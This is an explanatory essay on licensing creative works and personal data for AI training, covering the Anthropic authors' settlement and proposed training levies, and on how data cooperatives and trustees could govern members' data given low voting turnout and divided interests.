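If the EU Court of Justice follows Advocate General Szpunar's opinion, European publishers will have a stronger claim over the articles that chatbots look up every day than over those used in past training. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* gives one reason to doubt it, since a publisher cannot keep its articles out of Google's AI products without becoming harder to find in Google's search results.

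### Anthropic's settlement with authors

The largest payment so far came from a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup found in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was not illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. According to AP (2026), Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

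The settlement covers more than 482,000 books and pays about $3,000 for each, which the author and publisher may have to share. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that someone wilfully copies. At those rates, Anthropic risked roughly $360 million to $72 billion, so it had good reason to settle even though the court had ruled in its favour on training.

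A class action, like extended licensing, includes people by default. Authors did not have to organise beforehand, and anyone who did not want the settlement could opt out and sue alone. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books by the time of final approval. It helped that the payout was large enough to justify filling in a form and that books are easy to identify on a list. But the authors did not elect the people who bargained for them. A judge approved the settlement without a vote by the authors, and she rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

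The money was compensation for past piracy. Anthropic did not buy a licence for future books, and authors gained no say over what its models do with their writing. If other courts accept Alsup's reasoning, a developer could buy one copy of each book and owe nothing more. At a hypothetical $20 a copy, all 482,000 books would cost under $10 million. But other courts may disagree. Hollich lists an American decision that training a rival to Thomson Reuters's legal research service was not fair use, and a newer case against Anthropic. The $3,000 is therefore a poor guide to what a licence to train would cost.

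### Making developers pay by law

Because developers can decline a voluntary licence, some governments and campaigners want to make payment compulsory. India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed this in December 2025. Under its plan, developers could train on protected works without permission but would owe a share of their revenue, which collecting societies would distribute to registered rights holders. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that the plan gives nothing to the wider pool of shared knowledge that models also learn from. Hollich reports that an Indian case against OpenAI ended with training treated as fair dealing, the local equivalent of fair use, so developers there have little reason to pay unless the law changes.

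Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (November 2026) proposes a European version. It argues that even a well-functioning market for individual licences cannot reach most of the content in training data, because the largest developers deal with the largest owners and leave out small creators and small developers. Any company that sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund, wherever it trained the model. In exchange, owners could no longer opt their public content out of training.

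Most of the fund would go to creators and other rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would support libraries, archives, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Content behind a paywall would stay outside the system, so its owners could still refuse or sell a licence, and publishers could still charge for articles that a chatbot looks up. If the charge were 3 percent of €5 billion in revenue and two-thirds of the proceeds went to two million creators, each would receive an average of €50 a year. Those figures are invented, but any levy shared among so many people would probably give most of them a small sum.

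| Arrangement | Owners who do nothing | Can an owner refuse? | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence (Britain, Stim, RSL) | No works licensed | Yes | Yes |
| Extended licence (Tekst & Node) | Covered, with a right to payment | Usually, by opting out | Yes |
| Class settlement (Anthropic) | Bound, but must claim the money | By leaving the class | Only by risking a trial |
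| India's proposal | Covered; payment needs registration | No | Not if it earns money from the model |
| Open Future's proposal | Covered | Only by restricting access | Not if it sells model access in the EU |

A study for the European Parliament (2025) models how several systems would affect consumers, creators and developers, and finds that a compulsory licence with an officially set royalty does best under most assumptions. Relying on licensing markets alone leaves high costs for clearing rights and too little training data. The result depends on a regulator choosing a sensible rate, which creators and developers would dispute more than anything else.

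The Dutch project GPT-NL, which trains a model only on licensed material, tests whether a contract could serve the same purpose as a levy. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright* calls it a levy by contract and points out that the large commercial developers, whose revenue would make the system worthwhile, would never join voluntarily.

### What developers and creators object to

Developers mostly argue that they need no licence. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counts more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies and finds that fair use is central to most of them. He runs the Copyright Alliance, a lobby for rights holders, and thinks that licensing supports AI development. Developers also say that clearing permission for so much material is too difficult. West replies that collective licensing bodies have been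 clearing permissions for 40 years. That is a fair answer for published books and magazines, but it is less convincing for the open web, where most writers don't belong to such a body.

Their complaint about paying twice has more force. A developer that already has a contract with a publisher could owe a second fee for the same articles under a collective scheme. In Lov & Data's *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a Finnish government lawyer, raises the related question of whether Nordic societies may lawfully include uses in their licences that copyright exceptions already allow for free. The societies' view, set out in Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI*, is that developing or selling any AI model requires a licence. Some developers still prefer a levy. The French company Mistral called for one before Open Future published its plan, and a small developer may well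 prefer a predictable charge to many separate negotiations.

Creators' main objection is to losing the right to refuse. A levy would give a novelist who does not want a model to imitate her a small payment, but no way to stop the imitation. Open Future's proposal would let her put her work behind a paywall, which is little use to someone who needs readers to find it. Many creators also can't tell whether a developer has used their work. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, calls for a legal duty to disclose training data. It had more than 10,000 signatures when the British government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of a review.

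### What carries over to personal data

Copyright protects some of the data a cooperative might hold. A freelance translator's corrected texts are usually copyrighted works, so a cooperative of translators could act as a collecting society if its members had kept their rights. A patient's blood pressure or a driver's trips are facts, which copyright does not protect. Inria's *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (2026) treats copyrighted content and personal data as falling under separate legal regimes.

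Personal data does not suit a blanket licence, at least in the EU, because members would have to consent again to each new kind of use. A licence that depended on consent could not extend to non-members. EU law sometimes lets a company use ordinary personal data without consent on the ground of "legitimate interest", but people can object. A cooperative could organise objections in bulk, much as the Danish societies told their members to reserve their rights. The cooperative would earn money only if the developer still wanted the data enough to pay for it.

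A patient can also rarely prove that a model was trained on her record, whereas GEMA could show that ChatGPT recited its lyrics and an author could find her book on a list. Bartz and the other authors benefited from a law that sets minimum damages for each copied work, so nobody had to calculate the loss from each pirated book. The GDPR, by contrast, compensates people only for damage they can show.

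Illinois is an exception. Its law allows people to recover at least $1,000 in damages when a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without permission. Facebook settled a class action under it for $650 million. The plaintiffs didn't own their faces as property, so privacy plaintiffs seem to most need a fixed sum per person, which a legislature can grant without creating anything like copyright.

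A levy would be easier to transfer, because the amount depends on the developer's revenue and not on who owns each record. It could also pay for shared datasets or for the running costs that Driver's Seat could not meet. But under Open Future's plan, people would give up the right to refuse in return for a share of a fund, and that trade would be much worse for personal data. Someone who posted a recipe on a public forum may not mind it, but few people would accept it for their medical records. For sensitive data, the right to refuse is most of what members have to bargain with, so a cooperative should be slow to exchange it for a payment that legislators can later reduce.

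## Do members keep taking part?

A data cooperative can refuse a developer only while enough people stay in it. Members take part by supplying data or trading with the cooperative, by staying in it, and by voting or serving on its board. A cooperative can keep its members and sales even when few members vote. REI, an American outdoor retailer, has 25 million members (REI, 2025). It sold more than $3.5 billion of goods in 2023, but few members usually vote for its board (Sanford, 2025, *REI Co-op members reject company board picks after union campaign*).

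The tobacco pools collapsed when growers stopped delivering. But a cooperative can go on trading as before when its members stop voting, so the loss of participation is easy to overlook.

### How many members vote?

The most quoted figures come from American electric cooperatives, which distribute power in rural areas. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016) used US Department of Agriculture voting data for 2006 to 2011. In more than 70 percent of the cooperatives, fewer than a tenth of members voted in board elections. The article gives no sample size, and the data are about 15 years old. But Smith (2026), in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*, still relies on the figure, and notes that turnout often reaches 20 percent even in off-year city elections.

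For *2024 Findings from the Cooperative Governance Research Initiative*, Berner and Liang (2025) sent a survey to 3,594 American cooperatives, credit unions and policyholder-owned insurers, and 436 replied. Average turnout at the latest board election and annual meeting was 8 to 11 percent in consumer cooperatives (including credit unions), 17 to 28 percent in producer cooperatives and above 80 percent in worker cooperatives. The true averages may be lower, because chief executives filled in most of the forms and cooperatives that take governance seriously were probably more likely to reply.

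British building societies, which are savings and mortgage lenders owned by their customers, publish exact vote counts. At Coventry Building Society, 61,122 people voted in April 2026, or 4.93 percent of eligible members (Coventry Building Society's *AGM results* (2026)). Turnout at Nationwide, the largest society, is less clear. *Nationwide's AGM* (2026), by the shareholder rights group ShareSoc, puts it at about 10 percent in 2006 and 4 percent in 2025, and says that 9 million members can vote. Nationwide's *Results of AGM* (2025) shows about 672,000 ballots, which is 7 percent of 9 million but 4 percent of the more than 16 million members that Nationwide claimed that year. The 4 percent figure therefore seems to include members who could not vote, and turnout may have fallen less since 2006 than ShareSoc's figures suggest.

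| Organisation | Vote | Turnout | Counted among |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electric cooperatives | Board elections, 2006–2011 | Under 10% in over 70% of them | All members |
| US consumer cooperatives | Latest election and meeting, 2024 survey | 8–11% on average | All members |
| US producer cooperatives | Latest election and meeting, 2024 survey | 17–28% on average | All members |
| US worker cooperatives | Latest election and meeting, 2024 survey | 81–84% on average | All members |
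| Coventry Building Society | Annual meeting, April 2026 | 4.9% | Eligible members |
| Nationwide | Annual meeting, July 2026 | About 7% | About 9 million eligible |
| REI | Board election, 2025 | Unpublished; at least 0.46% by the union's count | 25 million members |

High turnout figures also need checking. Citizens Electric in Missouri regularly reported turnout above 90 percent, more than double the next highest in the Institute's data. The Institute thinks this was probably because a board committee could cast a ballot for any member who had once let a director vote for her and later didn't return a ballot herself.

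### Why so few vote

In an invented example, a data cooperative earns each member $5 a year. If a member needs 20 minutes to study the ballot and values her time at $15 an hour, voting takes $5 worth of her time, as much as she gains in a year. She receives the $5 whether or not she votes, so voting benefits her only if it changes the result and the better board then earns her more. If a better board would earn her an extra $1 a year for a three-year term, and she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the election, her vote is worth 0.3 cents to her. Economists call it rational ignorance when people don't inform themselves because the expected benefit is worth less than the time it takes.

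A dairy farmer has more to gain from taking part. If he delivers a million kilograms of milk a year and a better board would get him one more cent per kilogram, he would earn another €10,000 a year, which is worth an evening at a meeting. As this predicts, turnout in the survey is higher in producer cooperatives than in consumer ones. But size may explain as much of the difference as the money at stake does. The median worker cooperative in the survey had 7 members, the median producer cooperative 2,155 and the median consumer cooperative 8,900. Among electric cooperatives, turnout was typically 20 to 30 percent in small, remote ones and often below 5 percent in those around big cities.

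Many customers of electric cooperatives don't know that they are owners. Those who do know may have nothing to decide. In Berner and Liang's survey, 55 percent of the cooperatives that elect a board had not held a contested election in three years. Two-thirds had a nominating committee, which the board or its chair usually appointed. Members elected the committee in only 2 percent of cases, and fewer than 30 percent of the committees were responsible for finding several candidates for a seat.

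Outsiders can also find it hard to get on the ballot. One electric cooperative required challengers to collect 15 signatures, and another required 250. A Kentucky cooperative told a member who wanted to run that he no longer lived in the district with the vacant seat. After the election, the district map changed back.

### What makes members take part

If members considered only the money, almost nobody would vote in a large cooperative. In 2004 the British researchers Johnston Birchall and Richard Simmons proposed a model to explain why some do. In their model, members weigh individual benefits against costs, as described above, and may also act from habit. They also take part more when they share the group's goals, hold its values and feel that they belong to it. Among members of British consumer cooperatives, Birchall and Simmons found that these collective reasons mattered more to active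 members. People like to give public-spirited reasons for what they do, so surveys probably overstate the difference.

Birchall and Simmons add that motivation is not enough if members lack time or confidence, or if nobody asks them. *Re-Member-ing the Electric Cooperative* (Farrell, Grimley and Stumo-Langer, 2016) gives an example of what asking can do. An Ohio electric cooperative collected 2,246 comments from its members against federal limits on carbon emissions, more than twice the number who usually voted for its board. Sending a comment is easy, and the cooperative's managers wanted those comments, though they may have been less keen on high turnout in board elections.

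The economist Murray Fulton, co-editor of the thirteen case studies of troubled cooperatives, defined a member's commitment as a preference for doing business with the cooperative even when its price or service is a little worse than a rival's. In the earlier wheat example, where the mill matches the cooperative's price without holding back €5 a tonne, a farmer stays if belonging is worth at least that €5 to him.

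Whether members vote may be connected to whether they stay in a cooperative. In a survey of Swedish farmers published in 2009, P. Österberg and Jerker Nilsson found that members who felt they could influence their cooperative were more committed to it and trusted its board more. The survey cannot show which came first, since farmers who already like their cooperative may also feel that it listens to them. But it suggests that a sense of influence helps to keep members, even if they seldom use that influence.

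In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared irrigation systems, pastures and fisheries that local people managed together, to find what the lasting ones had in common. In those systems, users knew who could use the resource and what they could take. Rules suited local conditions, and most people affected by them could help to change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and users could settle disputes at little expense. Governments left users free to organise, and larger systems consisted of smaller units nested inside one another.

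The resources Ostrom studied supported between 50 and 15,000 people, who could often see when a neighbour took too much water. Members of a data cooperative are strangers. Data does not run out, but members can wear down each other's willingness to contribute, for example by leaking the shared data. Ostrom's rules on monitoring and graduated penalties would apply to such behaviour. Her principle of nested units suggests that a large cooperative should let members decide most things in groups small enough for them to know one another.

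### Is low turnout a failure?

Managers often take low participation as approval. Critics accused Delta EPA, an electric cooperative in the American South, of excluding Black members. Southern Changes' *A Question of Power* quotes its manager calling low attendance "a vote of confidence in the board". Jan TenBruggencate, who chaired the Kauai electric cooperative in Hawaii, told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that this would be a convenient belief, but that members might instead be frustrated or feel unqualified to choose.

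A better argument for not worrying is that satisfied members have little reason to vote, and dissatisfied ones can leave or become active. Kauai's turnout ranged from the low 20s to 43 percent and rose when electricity was expensive or an issue was contentious. At the American credit union SECU, challengers won all the seats they contested in 2023. CUSO Magazine's *Almost 100,000 Members Vote in SECU Election* reports that about 94,000 people voted in a later election and that the incumbents won easily. Managers who know that members can vote out board members may behave well even in years when few vote. Hansmann's point about mutual insurers also applies, since no outside owner profits at the expense of passive members.

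The argument is weakest where members can't leave. A household usually can't buy its electricity from another company, and the worst abuses the Institute describes are in electric cooperatives. The board of Choctaw Electric in Oklahoma raised members' bills by as much as $150 a year and gave its chief executive $2.1 million. Low turnout also protects incumbents directly. Smith explains that the sitting directors usually stay on if too few members attend to make an election valid. If the required number is very low, a few hand-picked supporters can decide the result.

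Members who don't take part can also lose the organisation itself. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Membership approval of a proposal to convert*, a credit union can convert if a majority of those who vote agree. At 5 percent turnout, just over 2.5 percent of members would be enough. Filson's *Democracy and Voting in Credit Unions* describes a merger vote at a credit union with $2.1 billion in assets, in which 7,331 of 157,655 members voted, about nine in ten of them in favour. High turnout doesn't always prevent a conversion, since almost every member of Dakota Growers Pasta voted before it converted, though those members had at least considered the question.

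### Two contested elections

In 2025 REI's board refused to put two candidates backed by the REI Union on the ballot. Bylaws dating from the early 2000s allow only board-approved candidates to appear on it. The union urged members to withhold their votes from the board's three nominees, and all three lost, including two sitting directors. REI did not publish turnout. The union counted more than 115,000 people who voted through a link on its website, under half a percent of the membership.

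Members could reject the board's candidates but not choose their own, and the bylaws let the remaining directors fill the empty seats. The vote still had some effect, and the new chief executive called it a clear sign that REI should listen more. In the next election, members chose two new directors, including a former head of the clothing company Patagonia, and re-elected a third (Shop Eat Surf Outdoor's *REI Co-op Adds Board Members and Shares Union Talk Update* (2026)).

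Nationwide's members had a real choice in July 2026, when James Sherwin-Smith became the first candidate nominated by members for its board since 2005. He had objected to Nationwide buying Virgin Money for £2.9 billion without a member vote. Nationwide said he lacked relevant board experience, according to City AM's *Nationwide accused of picking ‘unfair fight’ with member board candidate*. He lost by 532,151 votes to 75,939 (Nationwide's *AGM results* (2026)).

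The ballot's design may have determined the size of that defeat. Its first option was a "Quick Vote", a single tick that followed all the board's recommendations and so counted against Sherwin-Smith. ShareSoc reports that 87 percent of voters used it in 2025. Nationwide's results do not include the 2026 figure, but if more than about 74 percent used it, he won among the members who marked each item separately. Those members were probably more sympathetic to him than other voters, and many people who used the Quick Vote may have meant to back the board, though nobody can tell how many did.

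### When contribution is automatic

A dairy cooperative notices at once when a farmer stops delivering milk, but a data cooperative's app may keep collecting records from someone who has forgotten installing it. Data can therefore keep coming in long after members stop voting. At Driver's Seat, thousands of drivers used the app while perhaps ten were members. A developer buying the data would still see plenty of it, and managers would lose no income by ignoring the members.

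Threatening to leave also gives data contributors less influence than it gives bank customers. A saver who leaves Nationwide takes her money with her, but a data contributor cannot take her records out of a model already trained on them. By the time she is unhappy enough to act, the decision she objects to may be impossible to reverse.

Suppose a cooperative has 500,000 members and 5 percent of them vote on selling permanent rights to its archive. A majority of 12,501 could then bind everyone, unless the law requires each member's consent. A minimum turnout would prevent this, but the same rule in a board election could keep the incumbents in office when too few members vote. A cooperative could therefore require a high turnout for irreversible sales and set no minimum for elections. It could also ask members to renew their permission every year. Renewal would show who still agrees, but the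 cooperative would lose people who were content and never answered the email.

### Which remedies work?

Making voting easier raises turnout a little. CUES's *Voter Turnout Statistics* (2020), from a company that runs credit union elections, reports that offering printed ballots on request alongside online voting generally raises participation by 2 percent. Kauai lets members vote by phone, online or by post, publishes an election guide and posts videos of the candidates. Its average turnout of 31 percent was among the highest in the country, but the cooperative is also small and remote, and its members were paying very high bills, which may also have contributed.

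Gifts and entertainment have a poor record of getting members to take part. When Randy Wilson, a folk musician, ran for the board of Jackson Energy in Kentucky in 2009, the annual meeting offered food, gospel music, free light bulbs, an antique car show and a skydiver. Fewer than 2 percent of members turned out. Wilson lost by 740 votes to 151, after staff handed hundreds of absent members' proxy votes to people at the meeting. In the 1980s and 1990s, some Southern cooperatives offered cash prizes to members who signed over their proxies. Members can sign for a prize without considering the issues, so a data cooperative that pays people should pay them for time spent on the issues. Paying all 500,000 members in the example $5 each to study a ballot would cost $2.5 million.

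Changing the rules had more effect at Jackson Energy, which banned proxy votes soon after Wilson's defeat. A newcomer beat a sitting director there in 2013.

Counting silence as a vote can raise turnout greatly, as it probably did at Citizens Electric, but whoever sets the default gains most of the power. A default that members still have to tick may not raise turnout. Nationwide introduced its Quick Vote in 2006, and turnout has not risen since, according to ShareSoc's figures. At the National Trust, a British conservation charity that also has a Quick Vote, between 50 and 57 percent of voters used it in 2024 (National Trust's *AGM 2024 voting results* (2024)). ShareSoc wants societies to exclude contested elections from quick votes. A data cooperative could go further and let each member name a person or group to follow, so that the board's view was only one of several defaults.

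When members elect delegates, one person studies a question on behalf of hundreds. Only 2 percent of the American cooperatives that elect a board use delegates. Each layer of delegates can move decisions further from members. Many local electric cooperatives jointly own the larger cooperatives that generate their power, and the local boards choose the larger cooperatives' boards. Smith found it difficult even to confirm who elects those larger boards. In 2000, Kit Carson Electric in New Mexico signed a long contract with one of the larger cooperatives, Tri-State. Tri-State's power later cost 8 cents a unit when the wholesale price was 4 cents, and Tri-State at first asked for $132 million to let Kit Carson leave.

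Small local units have the strongest statistical evidence for keeping members involved, though small cooperatives may attract people who were already keener. Small units also conflict with bargaining, which needs a large pool. Ostrom's nested units are one way to have both. For example, a translators' cooperative could let each language group settle its own terms of use and combine the groups only to negotiate.

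Choosing a panel of members by lot avoids the problem that one vote among thousands hardly matters. Suppose the cooperative of 500,000 picks 200 members at random and pays them $15 an hour to study a proposed licence for two eight-hour days. That costs $48,000, or about 10 cents a member, and each participant has a real chance of changing the outcome. But if only one in twenty of those invited agrees to come, the panel could be as unrepresentative as the people who vote now. Organisers can balance it by age, region or type of data, but not easily by interest in the subject. Electric cooperatives, credit unions and building societies have no record of panels like this, so a data cooperative would do well to try one on a reversible decision first.

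## Can a cooperative or trust act on what its members want?

Even if every member of a data cooperative voted, the result could leave them worse off as a group, because a vote counts how many members favour a proposal but doesn't measure how much each would gain or lose. An investor who owns the organisation has a different bias, towards the people most likely to take their business elsewhere. In *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership*, the economists Hart and Moore (1998) worked out when each arrangement leads to worse decisions than the other.

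### A members' vote and an outside owner

In Hart and Moore's model, the founders of a firm choose who will control it before anyone knows what decisions it will face. They can set up a nonprofit cooperative in which each customer has one vote, or give an outsider all the control and profit. When a decision comes up, each person knows more about their own gains and losses than the others do, and the model assumes that this stops them from renegotiating.

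Suppose, with invented figures, that five translators in a cooperative vote on a licence. Three would each lose 2, because the resulting model would take some of their work, and two would each gain 10. The members reject the licence by three votes to two, although it would bring the group a net gain of 14. The median member, who is in the middle when members are ranked from biggest loss to biggest gain, decides the vote. That member would lose 2, while the average member would gain 2.80.

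The two winners could save the licence by paying each of the other three members 3. Each of the three would then be 1 better off, and each of the two would still gain 5.50. But the three have a reason to exaggerate their losses, the two have a reason to understate their gains, and nobody can check the true amounts.

A majority can also approve a harmful deal. Suppose five patients vote on licensing their records. Three healthy members would gain 1 each, and two with a stigmatised illness would lose 10 each. The deal passes, although the members lose 17 overall. With data, approving a harmful licence is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one, because members can reconsider a rejected licence next year but cannot take their records back out of a trained model.

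An outside owner would make a different mistake. Suppose an investor-owned intermediary earns €100 a year from each of 100 contributors and could introduce better privacy checks for €300 a year. Ninety contributors value the checks at €10 each and have no better alternative to the intermediary. The other ten value them at €1 each and would leave if their terms got any worse. If the owner raises everyone's charge by €1, it collects only €100 more. If it raises the charge by €10, it collects €900 more from the ninety but loses €1,000 from the ten who leave. So the owner doesn't introduce the checks, although they are worth €910 to the contributors. Members of a cooperative would vote 90 to ten for the checks at a charge of €3 each.

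The owner's mistake depends on the ninety having no alternative. If they could easily move to a rival that offered the checks for €3, the owner would have to match it. Hart and Moore find that under perfect competition an outside owner makes the best possible decisions, while a cooperative usually does not. One reason is the gap between the median member and the average one, and the other is that a cooperative with lower costs than its rivals can shield its members from competition. For example, if it can handle data for €5 a member less than anyone else, members can keep an outdated system they are used to without anyone leaving over it.

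The result reverses when members all rank the options in the same order. They vote unanimously for the best decision, while an outside owner typically still caters to the customers who are about to leave. *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), which applies the same comparison to financial exchanges, concludes that a cooperative does worse relative to an outside owner as competition increases and as its members' interests become more skewed. Members of the general public who contribute data have few intermediaries to choose from, which favours a cooperative, but they also want very different things, which counts against one.

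Pirrong (1999), in *A Theory of Financial Exchange Organization*, objects that Hart and Moore leave out the bargains that members with different interests can make. In his model, some brokers on an exchange have low costs and trade a lot, while others have high costs and trade little. If the exchange charges a fee on each trade and shares the proceeds equally, it moves money from the low-cost brokers to the high-cost ones. When the difference in costs is large enough, the low-cost brokers can credibly threaten to set up their own exchange, so the others agree to a nonprofit exchange with no profits to share.

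Members of a data cooperative who have rare data could use the same threat to get better terms than a simple majority would give them. The threat would not help the two patients with a stigmatised illness unless a developer particularly wanted their records. This kind of bargaining protects members according to what they can sell elsewhere, which may have little to do with how much a decision hurts them.

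### When most members lose most votes

A cooperative has to decide many questions, and deciding each by a separate majority vote can leave most members disappointed. Suppose five patients vote on whether universities, drug companies and AI developers may use their records.

| Member | Universities | Drug companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
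| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | No | No | No |
| Eva | No | No | No |
| Result | No, 3–2 | No, 3–2 | No, 3–2 |

Ana, Ben and Cleo are a majority, but each of them loses on two questions out of three. Plus Magazine, which gives a similar example about household chores, calls this the Anscombe paradox. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe described it in 1976.

If the three questions matter equally to everyone, Ana, Ben and Cleo would each rather approve all three uses than none. If managers put the uses to a single vote, the package would therefore pass by three to two, although the same members would reject each use if they voted on it separately. Managers who write the ballot can thus choose the outcome by deciding whether to combine the questions.

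Letting only universities use the records would satisfy more people than either outcome. Ana, Ben, Dev and Eva would each get their way on two of the three questions, and Cleo would lose on all three. A board that knew its members well could find this compromise, but it would have to overrule a majority on the first question and explain why.

The paradox can't happen when the winning sides average at least three-quarters of the votes. For more than half the members to lose more than half the questions, more than a quarter of individual answers have to be on the losing side. In the example, six of the 15 answers are. A cooperative whose members mostly agree can vote on each question separately, but one that keeps splitting 51 to 49 should check how often the same people lose.

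### Does diversity harm real cooperatives?

*Dimensions of Member Heterogeneity in Cooperatives and Their Impact on Organization* (Höhler and Kühl, 2018) reviews research on how differences among members affect cooperatives, mostly farm cooperatives. Höhler and Kühl note that people often regard such diversity as a disadvantage, but that nobody fully understands its forms and effects. They distinguish differences between farms, between members and between their products. Members of a data cooperative could similarly differ in how much data they hold, in their own circumstances and in the kind of data they contribute.

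The most direct evidence comes from *Members of cooperatives*, in which Grashuis and Cook analysed 1,061 survey responses from one organic food and drink cooperative. They measured how far each member was from the median in age, education, farming experience, farm size and length of membership. Members further from the median tended to be less satisfied, and every measure except age contributed significantly to the pattern. Hart and Moore's model predicts this pattern if the cooperative's decisions suit the median member. However, the study covers only one cooperative, and unusual members may be harder to please for reasons unrelated to how it makes decisions.

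Huang, Schmit and Kong (2022), in *Higher member heterogeneity improves cooperative performance?*, found the opposite among Chinese cooperative unions, whose members are mostly cooperatives themselves. In 2,986 annual reports from 1,903 unions, sales per member were higher where a few members had supplied more than half the capital than where investment was more even. Huang and colleagues think members can strengthen a union by specialising, for example when one supplies seed, another runs machinery and a third sells the crop. They also interviewed 38 unions, and conclude that democratic control is a key reason diverse unions do well.

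Members who invest unequally may still want the same things, though. Chinese unions have 12 members on average, few enough to negotiate with each other, and they had usually worked together before. The result is therefore more encouraging for a federation of small data cooperatives than for a single cooperative with 500,000 members. Sales per member also don't show whether the smaller members got a fair share. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which large members of cooperatives used their influence over prices to benefit at the others' expense.

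Credit union borrowers want low interest rates, while savers want high ones. *Membership structure, competition, and occupational credit union deposit rates* examines credit unions that serve the employees of a single employer. When the employer is in control, the credit union sets rates to benefit all current and potential members, but when the members are in control, a majority can set rates to benefit itself. Democratic control can therefore serve the whole membership less well than control by someone with no stake in the rates, which is part of the case for a trustee.

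### Managers with their own aims

Diverse aims also make it harder to tell whether managers are doing what members want. If a wheat cooperative pays less for wheat than a nearby mill, its members can see that the manager is failing them. But when members want money, privacy and medical research in different proportions, a manager can usually point to one of these aims and claim success.

In a model by Herbst and Prüfer (2016), the owners of a firm, nonprofit or cooperative set the quality of what it produces, and the manager sets the price. The owners' decisions are costly whenever their goals differ. A data cooperative would probably divide decisions similarly, with members voting on permitted uses and managers negotiating the fee. Members who had argued for months about the uses might have little energy left to check whether the fee was good.

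Iliopoulos and Cook, in *The Internal Organization of the Cooperative Firm*, report a more hopeful view from Hansmann. In a small cooperative with one purpose and similar members, control may be less of a problem than in an investor-owned firm of the same size, because the directors earn most of their income through the cooperative and watch it closely. Few directors of a data cooperative would earn most of their income through it.

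Hakelius and Hansson (2016), in *Members’ attitudes towards cooperatives and their perception of agency problems*, found that members' perceptions of whether managers and directors serve them significantly explain their attitudes to their cooperatives. The study measured perceptions, and members of a data cooperative rarely see the contracts, so they could trust managers who don't serve them or distrust managers who do.

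### Keeping members alike

Firms with many owners usually limit ownership to one class of patrons, and Hansmann observes that they also give those owners the same kind of stake. Even investor-owned companies do this, by issuing identical shares. Worker-owned firms usually belong to one group doing much the same job, such as the drivers of a bus company or the senior lawyers in a law firm. Hansmann points out that owners whose interests differ spend time and effort arguing, and that their votes can follow the median member's preference or favour those who are better informed or control the agenda.

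He relies on casual observation here and says systematic evidence is lacking. He also can't tell whether most of the cost comes from the process of deciding or from the decisions themselves. A data cooperative would need to know which, because online meetings and better ballots can lower the cost of deciding but would not have changed the result for the five translators.

A cooperative that keeps its members alike limits what it can sell. A cooperative of radiologists, like a farm cooperative that handles a single crop, would have only one product. It would miss the chance to offer scans linked to records from family doctors and pharmacists, and its income would depend on developers continuing to want scans.

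Restricting membership also harms the people kept out. Pirrong reports that the New York Stock Exchange had not changed its number of members between 1929 and 1999. When the Chicago futures exchanges admitted more people, they created new classes of membership with limited trading rights, which protected the original members from competition. A translators' cooperative could similarly exclude part-timers or recent graduates and claim it was preserving a shared outlook. The people it excluded could still sell their own data and undercut the cooperative.

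Members can also become less alike after they join. *Member Heterogeneity in Agricultural Cooperatives* compares cooperatives that adjusted to this with others that failed. Dairy Farmers of America kept each member's investment in proportion to how much they used the cooperative, so heavy users no longer depended on other people's capital. The Canadian grain company Agricore United was less successful because many of its farmers no longer thought they needed a cooperative to protect them. They had started growing canola, lentils, peas and beans, which they sold on the open market. The article's cases were chosen to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often either outcome happens. The article's advice is to redraw a cooperative's purpose around what members still have in common. This seems sound for data too, but each change leaves some members out.

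### What a trustee can do that a vote cannot

A trustee has to serve the beneficiaries' interests but does not need to ask what they prefer. She could accept the translators' licence without persuading the three who would lose. If the two winners' gains came as fees that she distributed, she could also divide them so that everyone was better off.

But she would still have to know how much each member stood to lose. If she asks, members who expect compensation will exaggerate. If she doesn't ask, she may miss a loss that only they know about. Suppose she estimates that each of the three will lose 2, but each actually loses 7. Together they lose 21 while the others gain 20, so she has approved a harmful deal in good faith.

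Members' interests in data are also harder to define than their interests in money. In a 1984 English court case over the mineworkers' pension fund, the trustees appointed by the miners' union opposed investing abroad or in industries that competed with coal. The judge held that trustees must set aside their own political views and act in the beneficiaries' best interests, which for a pension fund normally means their financial interests. The ruling protected pensioners and widows, who had little to gain from saving mining jobs, from a policy that suited working miners.

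A strict duty of this kind suits a pension fund because almost everyone wants a larger pension. People who contribute data may care more about who uses it than about the payment. Even if many beneficiaries object to military use of their recordings, a trustee whose terms mention only financial benefit might have to license the recordings to a weapons company. The founders can avoid this by listing forbidden uses, but they can't list uses that nobody has invented yet. Delacroix and Lawrence would let people choose among trusts with different terms. Each trust would then have fairly like-minded beneficiaries, so a trust may need similar people almost as much as a cooperative does.

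Beneficiaries of one trust will still disagree, and English law requires trustees to treat them fairly. Trustees have long faced this when one person receives a fund's income during her lifetime and another receives the capital after her death. They can't invest everything for high income now and leave nothing for the second person. The conflict described earlier between older and younger translators, over whether to sell permanent rights for a lump sum, is similar. A trustee could sell the rights and pay the money out over ten years to everyone who had contributed, including people who had since retired.

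However, fairness doesn't determine what she should do about the five patients. She can't simply add up gains and losses, because the two with a stigmatised illness are entitled to her protection too. She could protect them in ways a majority vote would not, by excluding their records or by refusing the deal if the developer insisted on having them.

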